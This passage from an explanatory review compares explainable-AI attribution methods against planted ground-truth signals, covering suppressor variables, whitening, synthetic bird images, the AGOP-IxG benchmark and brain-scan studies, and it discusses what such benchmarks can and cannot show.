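Researchers studied planted signals in much simpler data before trying them on whole brain scans. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* showed that popular methods give importance to suppressors even when the model is linear. On the T and L images described earlier, edge filters sometimes performed better than the attribution methods.

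Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested whether whitening the data would improve the attributions. Whitening replaces the original features with mixtures of them that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The researchers applied five whitening procedures, one of them only approximate, to the T and L images and explained the resulting models with 16 attribution methods. Three of the procedures raised the average scores nearly to the level for images without correlated noise, but the gains varied widely between attribution methods and models.

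The two-voxel example shows why whitening helps and why it isn't a cure. With x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, the procedure called sphering produces the new features

z₁ = (2s + n)/√5, z₂ = (2n − s)/√5

The best decoder is now 0.89z₁ − 0.45z₂, so the second weight is half as large as the first instead of equal to it. z₂ now contains some of the signal (their correlation is −0.45), so it is no longer a pure suppressor. The weights match the associations with the target exactly, but only because the features have changed. A high score for z₂ therefore doesn't mean the second voxel itself carries signal.

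Partial regression replaces each feature with the part that the other features don't predict. It gives the suppressor a weight of zero in the two-feature case, but the researchers note that this result does not extend to larger numbers of features. On the images, it was one of the two least effective procedures.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measured how much a network uses the planted features instead of assuming that it uses them. They trained a network on silhouettes of artificial birds, removed one body part at a time, and took the change in the output as the reference score for that part. The training images included birds with missing parts, so the altered birds were similar to images the network was trained on. But if either the beak or the tail is enough for the network to recognise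 a bird, removing only one of them doesn't change the output, so both get a reference score of zero.

The best method depended on the similarity measure. DeepLift and Integrated Gradients had the highest histogram intersection, at 0.38. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for many altered copies of the input, had the lowest, at 0.29. But LIME scored highest on a version of AUC, at 0.93, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.51, about the level of chance. LIME also had the best Kullback–Leibler divergence. LIME assigned scores to whole segments of the image, which kept the background separate from the bird, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues think this explains its high AUC.

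They also tested numerical tables with three features. By histogram intersection, the plain gradient scored 0.98 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.64. This result was almost inevitable because the reference records how the output changes when a feature drops by one-hundredth of its range, which is very nearly the gradient. The gradient had no such advantage on the bird images, where the reference came from removing whole parts.

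The benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) illustrates the risk of assuming that a network ignores irrelevant features. The data had 20 features, of which 14 or 15 were noise. Katakam compared four existing methods with a new one. The new method filters each gradient to keep the directions that were important across the training data, then multiplies the result by the input's difference from the average. In the hardest task, where features acted in combination, the new method gave 40% of the attribution to the noise features, compared with 54% for Input×Gradient.

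These may not all be errors by the attribution methods. In that task, the networks classified every training example correctly but only about 84% of new ones. Katakam attributes the gap to random errors in the labels, but a network has to memorise individual examples to reproduce such errors, and the noise features can help it do so. If the network uses the noise features this way, a faithful map should give them some of the attribution, and a method that filters them out would score higher while describing the network less accurately. Shuffling the noise features in the test data would show how much the trained networks depend on them, which retraining networks without those features would not.

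### How much do planted signals have in common with real ones?

Researchers often object that planted signals are too easy to see. An artificial lesion or a watermark stands out, so a method that simply highlights conspicuous features scores well. Clark and colleagues recommend planting signals that blend into the image. The single-structure targets in the brain study largely meet this standard, because a caudate that is slightly larger than expected does not stand out. The lesion stage meets it less well, because the lesions are bright on the scans.

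The objection still partly applies to unaltered scans, because the prediction task is artificial. Diseases rarely affect one structure while leaving everything related to it unchanged. The correction removes what a structure shares with the rest of the brain, and with it the redundancy that makes real maps hard to judge. Siegel and colleagues also trained on more than 36,000 scans in most tasks, whereas no dataset in the fMRI benchmark had more than 58 people.

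In their own medical example, they trained networks to predict age and compared the attribution maps of 142 people with multiple sclerosis with those of similar healthy people. The result differed between attribution methods, so it remains uncertain. The ventricles contributed more to the predicted age in patients according to LRP, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, but less according to SmoothGrad, DeepLift and Input×Gradient.

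The planted signals give limited reason to trust the second group of methods. The disagreement is about the ventricles, the kind of high-contrast structure on which LRP had done comparatively well. The task also involved many regions at once, and the scans came from people with a disease that the networks had not been trained to recognise.

New methods can also lose their advantage on real data. Katakam's method placed the least attribution on noise features in all three artificial tasks. But in retraining tests on real income and credit card default datasets, all five methods performed almost equally, and Katakam's came last on the income data. These results don't contradict each other, because the retraining test ranks features for the whole dataset, while the artificial tasks tested individual explanations. However, results on the artificial tasks can't be used to predict which method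 will be better for selecting features.

When a method is tested on a planted signal, a failure is more informative than a success. If the method marks the wrong structure when only one can be right, a user needs a specific reason to trust it on a harder problem. A method that marks the correct structure may still fail when the signal is weak, spread over many regions or duplicated elsewhere.

The most useful planted signal therefore resembles the intended application. For fMRI, researchers could take ordinary scans from about as many people as in a typical study and train a network to predict the part of one region's activity that the other regions do not explain. They could then make the task harder by spreading the target over several regions or leaving in some of the shared activity, and see at what point each method stops finding the target.
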